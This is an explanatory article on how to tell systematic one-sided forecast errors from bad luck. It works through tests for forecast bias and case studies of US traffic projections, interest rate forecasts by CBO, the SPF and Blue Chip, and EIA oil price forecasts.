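# Persistent one-sided errors in expert forecasts, and what they imply for predictions of AI progress

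## What is a persistent same-sign error, and how can it be told from bad luck?

A persistent same-sign error occurs when many successive forecasts of the same quantity miss in the same direction. Economists predicted for years that interest rates would rise while rates fell, and energy agencies projected flat solar installation while it grew exponentially. Researchers now ask whether forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) go wrong in a similar way. To answer, they need to distinguish systematic error from a run of bad luck, and counting the misses is not enough to do that.

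Forecasts of road traffic in the United States are an example. Every few years, the U.S. Department of Transportation sends Congress a report on the state of the roads, with a 20-year projection of vehicle miles traveled, the total distance that all vehicles in the country drive in a year. The edition that came out in 2012 put that year's total at 3.3 trillion miles, but Americans drove about 2.97 trillion. Sundquist (2013), in *New travel demand projections are due from U.S. DOT*, reviewed six editions and found that all 61 yearly projections old enough to check were too high.

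The forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast, so the error for 2012 was about −0.33 trillion miles. A positive error means the forecast was too low. Some authors subtract the other way round, so the signs in published tables need checking. A vintage is the set of forecasts issued at one date, such as one edition of the traffic report. The horizon is the time between the date a forecast is made and the date it is about. When many forecasters answer the same question, the consensus forecast is the mean or median of their answers.

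*Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?* (Seong and Lee, 2025) defines bias as the expected value of the forecast error, meaning the average error if the same forecaster kept forecasting under the same conditions indefinitely. Nobody observes that average, so people infer bias from a limited number of errors. Luck can therefore produce a run of misses in one direction even when the forecaster is unbiased.

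### The basic tests

The simplest test is to average all the errors at one horizon and compare that average with its standard error, which measures how much the average would vary by chance. For independent errors, the standard error is their standard deviation divided by the square root of their number. If the average is more than about two standard errors from zero, chance alone would produce it less than one time in twenty. For the Bank of Korea's inflation forecasts made one quarter ahead, Seong and Lee had 36 errors with an average of −0.20 percentage points and a standard error of 0.12. That average is about 1.65 standard errors below zero (p = 0.10), so an unbiased forecaster would show an average at least that far from zero about one time in ten. This is only weak evidence that the Bank forecast too high.

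An average can also hide errors that cancel. At a fixed horizon, the Bank's errors tended to stay negative in 2013–2016 and 2019–2020, when inflation was below the Bank's target, and positive in 2021–2022, when it was above. Seong and Lee split the one-quarter-ahead errors by whether inflation was below or above target at the time of the forecast. The forecasts were clearly too high when inflation was below target and, less clearly, too low when it was above. In both cases they leaned toward the target, but the overall average barely showed this.

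The sign test counts how many errors are positive and ignores their size, so one extreme year cannot dominate the result. If errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the count behaves like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. If six errors out of six are on the same side, the two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 0.03. As Diebold and Lopez (1995) point out in *Forecast Evaluation and Combination*, the test checks whether the median error is zero, which is the same as a zero mean only if the errors are symmetric.

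Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz proposed a regression in 1969 that asks for more. It fits a straight line to past pairs of forecasts and outcomes:

outcome = a + b × forecast + residual

When outcomes are regressed on a good forecaster's predictions, the line has intercept a = 0 and slope b = 1, and the analyst tests both at once. This regression can catch errors that depend on the forecast. The Bank of Korea's inflation forecasts four quarters ahead had an average error of only 0.13 points, well within chance, but the fitted intercept was 1.56 and the slope 0.42. On that line, a forecast of 4% went with an outcome of about 3.2%, and a forecast of 1% with an outcome of about 2%. With only 26 observations, the exact figures are unreliable, but chance is unlikely to explain such a large departure from 0 and 1.

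A final check is to compare the forecast with a no-change forecast, which assumes that the future value will equal the latest known one. A no-change forecast takes almost no effort to make, so a forecaster who cannot beat it has added nothing. The 2012 traffic report used data from 2008, when Americans drove 2.974 trillion miles. Repeating that figure for 2012 would have missed the actual total by about 5 billion miles, compared with the department's miss of some 330 billion. Goodhart and Lim (2011), in *Interest Rate Forecasts*, ran a version of this check by regressing the actual change in New Zealand's interest rate on the change its central bank had predicted. A slope near one means that the predicted changes were informative. The slope was 1.02 at two quarters ahead and 0.11 at four.

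### Mean, median and most likely value

Before applying any of these tests, we need to know which quantity the forecaster meant to report, such as the mean or the median. Suppose a price will be 90 with probability 30%, 100 with probability 40%, and 150 with probability 30%. The median and the most likely value are both 100, and the mean is 112. A forecaster who knows these probabilities and reports the median will have errors of −10, 0 and +50, which average +12. Given enough data, the mean-error test will indicate a "bias", but the sign test will not. A forecaster who reports the mean will pass the mean-error test but will forecast too high 70% of the time.

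When outcomes are skewed, a correct median forecast is consistently above or consistently below the mean, and a correct mean forecast can produce long runs of small errors in one direction with a rare large error in the other. Goodhart and Lim think something like this happens with interest rates. While rates are rising, they will most likely keep rising, but each quarter there is a small chance that they turn. A forecaster who averages over both possibilities will predict rates below the actual path for as long as the rise lasts, without having made a mistake.

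The remedy is to use a test designed for the quantity being forecast. *Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality* (2023) adapts the Mincer-Zarnowitz regression to quantiles, including the median, so an analyst can test a median forecast as a median. This matters for forecasts of dates, because if there is some chance that an event never happens, its date has no finite mean but can still have a median.

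### Overlapping forecasts

The simple versions of these tests treat every error as independent evidence, which is wrong when forecast horizons are long. Suppose a quantity stays at 100 in years 1 to 5, and in year 6 an unforeseeable event raises it permanently to 110. Each year a careful forecaster predicts the value five years ahead, and the best available prediction is the current value.

| Forecast made in year | For year | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
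|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 100 | 110 | +10 |
| 2 | 7 | 100 | 110 | +10 |
| 3 | 8 | 100 | 110 | +10 |
| 4 | 9 | 100 | 110 | +10 |
| 5 | 10 | 100 | 110 | +10 |
| 6 | 11 | 110 | 110 | 0 |

The first five forecasts are all too low. A naive two-sided sign test on them gives a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 0.06, just above the usual threshold for declaring a bias. A naive test of the mean error does worse, because the five errors are identical, so the standard error is zero and the ratio of the mean error to it is infinite. But all five errors came from one surprise, which had to point one way or the other. With a ten-year horizon, the same surprise would have produced ten errors and a sign-test p-value of 0.002.

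Diebold and Lopez show that this is a general property. Even the best possible forecasts made k periods ahead can have errors that are correlated with those of up to k − 1 neighbors on either side. They sort the errors into k series, each containing every k-th forecast, so that no two forecasts in a series overlap. The analyst tests each series at a threshold k times stricter and declares a problem if any series fails. For annual forecasts five years ahead, the threshold drops from 0.05 to 0.01, and a sign test needs at least eight errors, all on the same side, to get below that. Collecting eight errors in each of the five series takes forty years of forecasts, and most disputed records are much shorter.

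An easier check is to ask what the forecaster could have known. In the example, the forecaster in year 5 had not yet seen a miss. The rise became visible in year 6, and the next forecast took it into account. According to Diebold and Lopez, the errors of an optimal forecast should be unpredictable from information available when the forecast was made, and the other properties of optimal forecasts follow from this one. So misses count against a forecaster when they continue in the same direction in forecasts issued after the earlier misses had come to light.

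### What happened to the traffic projections

The 61 errors are all on one side, but they come from only six reports and are not independent. Each report has an error for every year from 2008 to 2012, the years of a deep recession and its aftermath, so those five years account for 30 of the 61 errors. Treating all 61 errors as independent gives a p-value below one in a quintillion. Treating the six reports as independent gives 0.03, but they were not independent either.

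Traffic growth began to flatten in the 1990s, and by the late 2000s total traffic was falling, but the slope of the U.S. Department of Transportation's projections stayed nearly constant from one report to the next. Sundquist (2014), in *U.S. DOT highway travel demand estimates continue to overshoot reality*, attributes this to the department's method. It added up estimates from state and local agencies, which could be as simple as an assumed growth rate applied to a base figure, and those agencies had mostly not revised their assumptions. Sundquist notes that one of the two trend lines in the department's February 2014 report still had traffic growing by 1.85% a year, the same as in the previous report, although actual growth over the three years after 2010 had been −0.7%, 0.3% and 0.6%. By then anyone could have guessed the sign of the next error from the last one, which is good evidence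 of bias.

Streetsblog's *The Feds Quietly Acknowledge the Driving Boom Is Over* (2015) reported in January of that year that the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), the department's road agency, had made a much lower forecast, with driving per person roughly flat. In May, FHWA (2015) forecast that total driving would grow 1.04% a year from 2013 to 2033. Applied evenly to each year, that rate gives 3.18 trillion miles for 2019 and 3.38 trillion for 2025. The totals in FHWA's *Traffic Volume Trends* (2026) are 3.26 trillion and 3.32 trillion, so the error is positive for 2019, at about 2.6% of the forecast, and negative for 2025, at about 1.8%. The pandemic came between those years, and traffic dropped to 2.90 trillion miles in 2020.

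The run of same-sign errors ended just as traffic picked up again. From 2013 to 2019 traffic grew by about 1.5% a year, faster than the 1.36% in the lower of the two forecasts that Sundquist had criticized in 2014. Sundquist had suggested the 2003–2013 trend, about a fifth of that rate, as a better guide, but it would have put the 2019 total about 7% too low. A forecaster can be right that earlier forecasts were biased and still overcorrect. FHWA (2025) has since cut its growth forecast again, to 0.6% a year for 2023–2053, and it is too early to score the new one.

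### Forecast or scenario

The two trend lines in the February 2014 report may have been scenarios rather than forecasts. A scenario projects what follows from stated assumptions, and its author may not regard it as a forecast. The 1.36% line showed what would happen if 1995–2010 growth continued. FHWA's later editions come in three versions, based on pessimistic, baseline and optimistic economic outlooks from an outside firm.

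A scenario can miss because its assumptions were wrong or because the reasoning from them was. FHWA's 2015 baseline assumed that oil would climb back to around $100 a barrel by 2019. Oil stayed well below that, and cheap fuel encourages driving, so some of the positive error in 2019 probably came from the oil price assumption rather than the traffic model. An analyst could separate the two by rerunning the model with the actual oil price, income and population.

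"It was only a scenario" is a reasonable defense when the author stated the assumption beforehand and that assumption caused the error. The defense is weaker when people treat the middle scenario as the expected path, and the traffic projections were used directly to estimate how much the country needed to spend on highways. In the 2014 report, moving from the higher traffic projection to the lower one cut the annual spending needed to maintain the roads by 24%, or $21 billion. Energy agencies defend their solar projections in the same way, and the defense has the same problem.

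### Famous failures

The traffic projections are famous because of a chart. *Rear-view mirror predictions on US motor travel*, from CNU, an organization of urban planners, includes a version in which successive projections all rise at the same steep angle from an actual line that has gone nearly flat. People share the chart because the failure is so striking, whereas forecasts that scatter evenly around the outcome make a dull picture.

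A collection of such charts therefore cannot show how common the failure is. If a thousand agencies each issued six unbiased forecasts that did not overlap, about 31 agencies would miss in the same direction all six times by luck alone, enough to fill a convincing collection. Overlap between forecasts would add many more.

To measure how often forecasters err in one direction, we need forecasts collected without regard to how they turned out. *The changing accuracy of traffic forecasts* comes closer to that, with forecasts for 1,291 individual road projects in the United States and Europe rather than for national totals. Traffic was 6% below forecast on average, and the typical miss in either direction was 17%. After an adjustment for high unemployment in 2008–2014, average traffic was 1% above forecast, so one recession accounts for all of the apparent bias. Traffic tended to exceed the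 forecast on projects that opened from the 1980s to the early 2000s and to fall short on later ones. Even this collection is not a random sample, since many agencies never kept their old forecasts.

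## Did economists keep missing interest rates in the same direction?

Professional forecasters overestimated interest rates for most of the decline from 1981 to 2020. Over that period, the yield on the ten-year US Treasury note, the annual return an investor gets for lending to the US government for ten years, fell from above 15% to below 1%. In 2022 forecasters erred in the other direction, when yields rose much further than they had predicted.

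Interest rate forecasts are unusually well documented. The Philadelphia Fed, part of the US central bank (the Federal Reserve, or Fed), runs the quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters (SPF). Its panelists forecast the current quarter and the next four, and its documentation says their yearly forecasts of the ten-year rate have extended two years further since 2009. The Blue Chip consensus averages about 50 private-sector forecasts. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget projections for Congress, forecasts interest rates to project what the government will pay on its debt, and it regularly compares its old forecasts with what happened.

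### The size of the errors

CBO (2023) compared its own forecasts with the Blue Chip consensus and with the Administration's forecasts, which underlie the President's budget. For each forecast made at the start of a year, it compared the average predicted rate over that year and the next, or over five years, with the actual average. The two-year forecasts date from 1984 to 2021 and the five-year forecasts from 1984 to 2018. CBO calculates errors as forecast minus outcome, but the table shows outcome minus forecast. All figures are for the ten-year rate, in percentage points.

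| Forecaster | Mean error, two years | Average miss, two years | Mean error, five years | Average miss, five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBO | −0.4 | 0.7 | −0.9 | 1.0 |
| Blue Chip consensus | −0.5 | 0.7 | −1.0 | 1.1 |
| Administration | −0.3 | 0.8 | −0.5 | 1.1 |

At five years, forecasts that were too high account for about 95% of the average miss for both CBO and the Blue Chip consensus. At two years, they account for about 80% for CBO and 85% for Blue Chip. The average miss ignores direction, so it is the sum of the contributions from forecasts that were too high and too low, while the mean error is the difference between them. For CBO at five years, the average miss is 1.0 and the mean error is 0.9, so forecasts that were too high contribute 0.95 and those that were too low contribute 0.05. The Administration's mean error was smaller because large misses in both directions partly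 canceled, but its forecasts were no more accurate.

Inflation, which feeds into interest rates, also fell over this period, but overestimating it explains little of the error. CBO's five-year forecasts of the rate on three-month Treasury bills were 1.2 percentage points too high on average, while its inflation forecasts were only 0.2 points too high. Its forecasts of the rate after subtracting inflation were still 0.9 points too high. CBO attributes the error to slow-moving forces that pushed rates down, such as an aging population, slower economic growth and more saving in emerging economies. Forecasters underestimated how much these would matter and how long they would last.

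The one-sided error in interest rate forecasts grows with the horizon. Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *Learning About the Long Run*, scored the SPF's forecasts of the three-month bill rate from 1981 to 2019. The mean error was −0.18 percentage points one quarter ahead, −0.34 at two quarters, −0.52 at three and −0.70 at four. The four-quarter error is more than three and a half standard errors from zero, even after allowing for overlapping forecasts. Individual panelists erred in much the same way as the average, so a few outliers cannot be responsible.

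Many people know the SPF's ten-year record through a chart by the economist Torsten Slok, which John Cochrane (2021) posted on his blog in *Interest rate survey*. It shows successive forecasts rising while the actual rate falls. The chart is weak evidence by itself, but broader studies support it. In *A Comprehensive Empirical Evaluation of Biases in Expectation Formation*, Eva and Winkler (2023) tested biases that researchers had reported in surveys of economists, using Blue Chip interest rate forecasts from 1988 onward. Most of the biases faded in later data, but the average error in bond yield forecasts persisted at both short and long maturities. CBO (2025) has since added the SPF to its regular comparison of forecasts.

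### Against a no-change forecast and the bond market

A no-change forecast of the ten-year yield would have done about as well as the panel a year ahead. Stark (2010), in *Realistic Evaluation of Real-Time Forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters*, compared the two for 1993–2007 using root-mean-square error, a measure of the typical miss that gives extra weight to large ones. Four quarters ahead, the panel's error was 0.98 percentage points, about 2% larger than the no-change forecast's, a difference that was not statistically significant. One quarter ahead, the panel's error was 12% smaller, but Stark attributes much of its short-range advantage to panelists having already seen the first month of the current quarter. For unemployment, the panel's error was 23% smaller than the no-change forecast's at four quarters.

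A forecast of no change would also have been too high while yields were falling. Between January 1984 and January 2022 the ten-year yield dropped from about 11.7% to 1.8%, or roughly a quarter of a point a year. The midpoint of a two-year window is one year ahead, so a no-change forecast made every January would have had a mean error of about −0.26 points. For a five-year window, whose midpoint is two and a half years ahead, the mean error would have been about −0.65. CBO's mean errors for these windows were −0.4 and −0.9. By this rough arithmetic, about two-thirds of CBO's error came from failing to foresee the decline, and the rest came from predicting a rise that did not happen.

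Bond prices offer another benchmark because they contain an implied forecast of interest rates. Suppose investors cared only about expected returns, apart from a fixed reward for holding long bonds. A ten-year yield unusually far above the three-month rate would then mean that they expected rates to rise, and the ten-year yield should rise too. For a gap of two percentage points, the theory implies a rise of about 0.05 points over the next quarter. In data from 1961 to 2019, Farmer and colleagues found that the ten-year yield instead tended to move about 0.14 points down after a gap that wide, compared with quarters when there was no gap.

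Their data include the long rise in rates before 1981, so the later decline alone cannot explain the failure. Bond prices also implied rate increases that did not happen.

### When the errors changed sign

In early 2021, forecasters expected consumer prices to rise by roughly 2% in 2022. Prices rose by 8.0%, the fastest rate in 40 years, and CBO reports that the Fed responded by raising interest rates more than forecasters had expected.

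Economists still underestimated the rise in yields after inflation had risen sharply. In January 2022, when the ten-year yield was about 1.8%, the Wall Street Journal polled 69 economists. According to the blog EconomicGreenfield (2022), their average forecast was 2.20% for December 2022, 2.54% for December 2023 and 2.84% for December 2024. The yield ended those years at about 3.9%, 3.9% and 4.6%, so the forecasts were too low by around 1.7, 1.3 and 1.7 points. These economists had predicted a gentle rise, much as their profession had done while yields were falling, but the actual rise was several times steeper.

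Traders also underestimated how much the Fed would raise interest rates in 2022. In February of that year, futures prices implied that the Fed would raise its main rate by about 1.5 percentage points before the end of the year (Kent Clark Center, 2022). The Fed raised it by 4.25 points.

Fed officials also misjudged where the rate would go, although they set it themselves. Since 2012 the Fed has published the dot plot, a chart of where each policymaker thinks the rate should be at the end of each of the next few years. In December 2015 the median official expected four quarter-point increases in 2016, and the Fed made one. In December 2021 the median for the end of 2022 was 0.9%, and the rate finished that year between 4.25% and 4.5%, about 3.5 points higher.

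Cochrane said in September 2021 that the dots followed the same pattern as the survey forecasts. Some of the one-sidedness before then may not have been a forecasting mistake. CBO points out that the Fed's recent forecasts describe the single most likely outcome, and sound forecasts of that kind can be too high or too low on average when the possible outcomes are skewed.

### Small errors since 2023

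Forecasts made after the jump have been more accurate. In early 2023, CBO expected the ten-year rate to average 3.9% over 2023 and 2024, and it averaged about 4.1%. For 2025, CBO forecast 4.1% in January and raised that to 4.3% by September, according to *CBO Releases Economic Projections From 2025 to 2028*, a summary by the budget watchdog group CRFB. The year's average was about 4.3%. The early 2023 and January 2025 forecasts were both about 0.2 points too low, well within CBO's normal range of error.

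Wall Street strategists' forecasts have tended to move with the market. Reuters' *Fed caution, inflation risks propel US Treasury yield forecasts higher again* (December 2024) reported a second month of rising forecasts, after the ten-year yield had jumped by about 0.7 percentage points to 4.50%. By late 2025 the yield had fallen to about 4.1%, and strategists polled for Reuters' *US 10-year Treasury yields priced for no inflation surprises* (November 2025) expected a modest rise from there.

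In January 2026, CBO (2026) also forecast a rise, from 4.1% in late 2025 to 4.3% by 2028. The following month, CBO (2026) estimated a roughly two-thirds chance that the 2026 rate would be between 3.5% and 4.8%. Forecasters still expect yields to rise, but 0.2 points over three years is much less than the full point economists predicted in January 2022 over a similar span.

### Did forecasters report their best guess?

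Judging economists' forecasts by these surveys assumes that they reported their best guesses. Cochrane doubts that they did, and suggests that respondents may give extra weight to the outcomes that would hurt most, which is also how risk enters market prices. Economists call the resulting average a risk-neutral expectation. It weights each outcome by its probability times how much an extra dollar would be worth in that outcome, with the weights rescaled to add up to one.

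Suppose the ten-year yield is equally likely to be 3% or 5% next year, so the ordinary average is 4%. Bond prices fall when yields rise, so bondholders lose money if the yield goes to 5%. If a dollar is worth three times as much to them in that case, weighting each yield by the value of a dollar gives weights of 25% and 75%, and the adjusted forecast is 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 5 = 4.5%. A forecaster who always reported the adjusted figure would be half a point too high on average, the same as the Blue Chip consensus at two years, without holding any mistaken belief.

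Cochrane also sees a commercial motive for leaning toward bad news: "Clients who make money don't complain. Clients who lose money do." He finds it odd that the economists who kept predicting higher yields probably worked for firms that had profited from holding long-term bonds for twenty years. His possible explanations include that the forecasts were adjusted for risk, that professionals are as prone to error as everyone else, and that they rightly feared a sharp rise that had not yet happened. Cochrane admits that he had been warning of such a rise for just as long.

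Under Cochrane's hypothesis, a forecast that is too high includes a term premium, the extra return that investors require for holding a long-term bond instead of a series of short-term ones. A rise of one percentage point in yields lowers the price of a ten-year note by about 8%, so a year-ahead forecast that is 0.4 points too high corresponds to a premium of roughly three percentage points a year. Long-term Treasuries did earn much more than short-term bills during the decline in yields, which pushed up their prices. The dispute is whether investors had demanded that extra return in advance or were surprised by it.

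The realized return alone cannot settle this. Economists can also estimate the premium from surveys, by subtracting the average short-term rate that forecasters expect over the life of the bond from its long-term yield. If forecasters overestimate short rates, the survey-based premium is too small, and investors earn more than it predicts. According to Farmer and colleagues, many economists conclude from the yield curve that the premium investors demand varies over time, while others, such as Kenneth Froot in 1989, suspect that bond traders make forecasting errors. Farmer and colleagues favor the forecasting-error explanation, and show that forecasters who learn slowly about the long run would produce the same yield-curve evidence even if the premium were constant.

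If forecasters answered with risk-neutral expectations, the survey-based premium would be close to zero, because the expected short rates would already include the adjustment for risk. But CBO currently expects the Fed's main rate to settle at 3.4% and the ten-year rate to reach 4.3%, a gap of 0.9 points. American Action Forum's *CBO Offers More Pessimistic View of Economy Than Other Forecasters* explains that CBO expects the ten-year rate to rise because term premiums will recover from the low levels of recent years. CBO evidently separates its forecast of short rates from what investors charge for risk.

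CBO's past errors also count against the hypothesis. CBO has no clients who lose money on bonds, and it says it aims for the middle of the possible outcomes. Yet its mean errors were within 0.1 points of those of the Blue Chip consensus at both horizons. The two sets of forecasts are not fully independent, because CBO can see private forecasts and market prices before it makes its own forecast and may adopt some of their bias.

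A fixed risk adjustment also fails to explain why forecasters' errors were correlated with their revisions. Farmer and colleagues found that when SPF panelists revised their three-quarter-ahead forecast of the bill rate, they did not change it enough. For every point they cut, the actual rate was on average another 0.62 points below the revised forecast. A fixed adjustment would raise all forecasts equally, so to create this pattern, the adjustment would have to grow whenever panelists cut their forecasts and shrink whenever they raised them.

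The direction of the adjustment is uncertain, too. In 2008 long-term Treasuries gained value while share prices collapsed, so yields fell in hard times. An investor who values Treasuries as insurance against such times puts extra weight on low yields, which would push a risk-adjusted forecast below the best guess. According to Reuters, the strategists in the November 2025 poll assumed that inflation would not be unexpectedly high, so their forecast left out the bad news that Cochrane's forecasters would have emphasized.

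The sharp rise that Cochrane feared came within months of his post, but it was too small to offset the earlier forecast errors. CBO's mean error of −0.4 at two years covers 38 annual forecasts and already includes the one from 2021. The errors add up to about −15 points, and it would take nine more misses as large as the +1.7 of 2022 to bring the total back to zero. Risk adjustment may well explain part of the lean in forecasts from banks and brokers, but it is unlikely to explain most of it.

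### How many separate events the record contains

CBO's record has 35 five-year forecasts, made annually, so at most seven of them can cover periods that don't overlap. The standard deviation of the errors was about 0.8 points. If all 35 errors were independent, the mean error of −0.9 would be almost seven standard errors from zero. With seven independent errors, it is about three standard errors from zero, so bad luck is still an unlikely explanation for the whole run.

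Even seven is too high a count, because all of these forecasts date from the same long decline. The forces that CBO blames for it, such as aging and higher saving abroad, operated for decades, so a forecaster who underestimated them could have missed in every window for the same reason. Having several panels adds little, because the SPF, Blue Chip, CBO and the Fed were all forecasting the same economy from the same news, and their errors rose and fell together. Their agreement shows that the mistake was widespread, but it is still evidence from only one decline.

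The surge after 2021 is a second event, and it also moved every panel's errors in the same direction at once. The record therefore contains one long decline, when forecasts were mostly too high, and one sharp rise, when they were far too low. In both cases, forecasters were slow to recognize where rates were heading. But two events are too few to establish that economists always forecast rates too high, or to predict whether their next large error will be an overestimate or an underestimate.

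## Have oil price forecasts been wrong in one direction?

Oil price forecasts have missed in one direction for years at a time, but the direction has changed twice since the 1980s. They were mostly too high in the 1980s and 1990s, too low during the boom of the 2000s, and too high again after prices collapsed in 2014 and 2015. Errors in interest rate forecasts also changed direction in 2022.

The most complete record comes from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Department of Energy's statistical agency. EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook* projects energy prices, production and consumption a decade or more ahead, and its retrospective reviews compare past projections with outcomes. The oil price in these reviews is what US refiners paid for imported crude, not adjusted for inflation. EIA subtracts the outcome from the projection, so its signs are the reverse of those used here.

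### Three runs of errors

EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2008 Retrospective Review* (2008) and *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022) together cover every edition since 1982. Of the editions from 1985 to 2012, 25 have a price forecast for ten years after the edition's first year. The table groups these editions by whether the forecast was too high or too low and gives the average price for each group.

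| Editions | Years projected | Price at the start | Projected price | Actual price | Sign of every error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–1994 (7 editions) | 1995–2003 | $19 | $40 | $22 | Negative |
| 1995–2005 (11 editions) | 2004–2014 | $22 | $29 | $75 | Positive |
| 2006–2012 (7 editions) | 2015–2021 | $72 | $97 | $51 | Negative |

The errors changed sign only twice across the 25 projections, so they came in long runs. But 14 projections were too high and 11 too low, so a sign test on all 25 shows nothing unusual. The mean error is about +$2 a barrel because the runs almost cancel, although the average miss is $39. A forecast that the price would stay at its level in each edition's first year would have missed by $31 on average.

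Shorter-term projections were also mostly wrong in one direction for years at a time. Of EIA's 124 projections for 1985–1999, 109 were too high. Of the 70 projections for 2004–2008 in editions from 1994 onward, 67 were too low, and the three exceptions were all for the first year projected in an edition. All 42 projections for 2015–2021 in the 2009 to 2014 editions were too high by at least 50%.

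Because of these runs, the share of projections that were too high depends on when someone counts. In the 2006 edition of EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective Review*, the share was 68% across all editions of the Outlook. In 2008, after two more years of rising prices, it was 59%. For Outlooks since 1994 alone, it was 28% in 2008 and 36% in 2022. A reader could conclude that EIA leans high or low, depending on which editions they include.

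The 25 projections also overlap heavily. They amount to three episodes: a long period of cheap oil, a boom and a collapse.

### Why the errors come in runs

Oil prices can move a long way and stay near the new level for years. In 1986 the average price fell from $27 to $14, and it did not get back to $27 until 2000. It then rose to $93 in 2008 and, apart from a dip in 2009 and 2010, stayed near or above $90 until 2014. One such shift can make a decade of ten-year projections wrong in the same direction, and the errors continue for longer if forecasters expect the shift to reverse.

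The starting prices in the table help separate unforeseen shifts from the path EIA assumed. In the first group, the starting price was close to the eventual price, so nearly all of the error came from predicting a rise that did not happen. In the second group, EIA predicted a rise, but the actual rise was about seven times larger. In the third, a little over half of the error came from projecting that an already high price would keep rising, and the rest came from the price collapse.

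According to Holte and Reiser's *Annual Energy Outlook Forecast Evaluation*, EIA's early forecasts assumed that the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC), a group of producers that limits output to support prices, would stay united and keep prices up. After prices collapsed in 1986, EIA cut its forecasts sharply but still assumed that growing demand would push prices up. Better drilling technology, investment outside OPEC, energy conservation and competition from natural gas held them down. EIA prepared its 1991 edition while prices were high after Iraq's invasion of Kuwait and projected a continuous rise, but prices fell in each of the next four years.

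During the boom, EIA expected prices to fall back toward normal. The 2005 edition had oil falling from $36 in 2004 to $28 in 2009, but the 2009 price was $59, even after the financial crisis. By 2012 EIA expected oil to stay expensive and projected $123 for 2015, but the price that year was $46.

Other forecasters besides EIA also expected expensive oil. In *Lessons of an Oil Market Analyst*, Michael Lynch recalls that the consensus until the collapse was that prices would keep rising. When the Department of Energy compared forecasts in 2014, his was so far below the others that people jokingly asked whether he was drunk, even though he had forecast a price about twice the historical average.

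EIA says its projections describe what would happen under stated assumptions, and the oil price path is one of those assumptions. EIA's analysts set the price path before they run the main model, and the model changes it only slightly. The defense that a projection is only a scenario is therefore weaker for oil prices than for road traffic, because the assumed price path is itself the forecast. EIA also publishes high-price and low-price cases alongside the main one. Holte and Reiser acknowledge that many readers nevertheless treat the main projections as forecasts.

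### Regressive expectations

Private forecasters also expected prices to return to normal. In *Are oil price forecasters finally right*, Reitz, Rülke and Stadtmann (2009) studied a Consensus Economics poll in which about 75 banks and consultancies forecast the oil price three months ahead. They used the average forecast from every third month between October 1989 and December 2008, so that the forecast periods didn't overlap.

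They tested for regressive expectations, meaning that forecasters expect a price to move back toward its normal, or fundamental, value. They fitted this equation:

expected change = a + b × last quarter's change + c × gap between the price and its fundamental value

Both b and c were negative, which means that forecasters expected recent moves to reverse and the gap to shrink. After a 10% rise in one quarter, the panel expected a fall of about 2% in the next. Looking at the gap alone, Reitz and colleagues estimated that the panel expected about 5% of it to close each quarter. At that rate, half the gap would take more than three years to close. With both terms in the equation, the estimate was about 3% each quarter.

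The estimate of c depends on what counts as the fundamental value. Reitz and colleagues tried three measures and chose the one based on China's oil imports because only it tracked the price closely enough. But they fitted it to data for the whole period up to 2008, so the panel could not have known this value when it made its forecasts. The estimate of b does not have this problem. *Nonlinear Expectations in Speculative Markets*, which uses the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters, also suggests that the pull toward normal is not constant. When the price was near its fundamental value, forecasters expected it to move away.

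On average, the actual oil price was about 6.5% above the Consensus Economics forecast. The average forecast was $32.10 and the average outcome was $33.80. The forecasts were fairly good in the 1990s, and most of the underprediction came after 2002. The Consensus forecasts' mean squared error was 13% larger than that of a forecast that the price would stay the same.

Reitz and colleagues attribute the error to a "peso problem", in which forecasters allow for a rare, large event that does not happen during the period under study. Goodhart and Lim suggest a similar explanation for forecasts of turns in interest rates. Reitz and colleagues fitted a model with two states, one in which forecasters expected the price to return to its fundamental value and one in which they expected little change. The weight on the first state rose from 2005 onward. The crash came in 2008, when oil fell from $145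 in July to about $30 in December.

That account fits 2005–2008 better than it fits the whole period. One quarter with the price at half the forecast would cancel about eleven quarters of average error, so it would take about seven such quarters to cancel the error over all 75 quarters. The sample already includes the 2008 crash, and the average error is still positive.

The evidence that the forecasts were biased is also weaker than the evidence that forecasters lacked skill. *Regressive Oil Price Expectations Toward More Fundamental Values of the Oil Price* (Reitz, Rülke and Stadtmann, 2010) used the same poll and period, but its tests detected no bias in the forecasts. It still found that a no-change forecast was significantly more accurate.

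### Surveys, futures and official forecasts

Alquist and Kilian (2010) also compared methods of forecasting oil prices one to twelve months ahead, using data from 1991 to early 2007. The no-change forecast tended to be more accurate than statistical models and much more accurate than surveys of professionals.

A futures contract fixes today the price of oil for delivery on a later date, so many people, including central bankers, treat futures prices as the market's forecast. In data through 2009, futures prices up to a year ahead were about as accurate as a forecast of no change, and those two to seven years ahead were less accurate. EIA's short-term forecasts, which are separate from the *Annual Energy Outlook*, had a mean squared error 8% smaller than that of a no-change forecast at one quarter ahead and 3% smaller at four quarters. Only the one-quarter improvement was even marginally statistically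 significant.

Over longer horizons, forecasters can improve on a no-change forecast by adding expected inflation to the current price. This reduced the mean squared error at five years by roughly 15%, because general price increases add up over that time.

As with interest rates, a no-change forecast can still produce a long run of errors in the same direction. For the 11 EIA editions from 1995 to 2005, it would have been too low every time, by an average of $54, compared with $47 for EIA. The advantage of a no-change forecast is that it leaves out predicted rises and falls, which forecasters have been unable to get right.

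Forecasters have missed most of the recent oil price swings, even though economists understand the oil market much better than they used to. Christiane Baumeister and Lutz Kilian point out that the causes of these swings, such as growing demand in developing countries, are hard to foresee (summarized in the AEA's *Why crude oil prices keep taking us by surprise*, 2016).

### Oil supply outside OPEC

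Forecasts of oil production outside OPEC were too low for longer than any run of one-sided errors in the price forecasts. Writing on the energy blog MasterResource, Lynch says that nearly all forecasts of production outside the Middle East had been too pessimistic since the early 1980s. A typical forecast had output rising for a few years, peaking and then declining. Lynch attributes this to forecasters' reluctance to predict discoveries when they do not know where new oil will be found. Output from known fields declines as companies pump them, so a forecast that leaves out most new discoveries will decline too.

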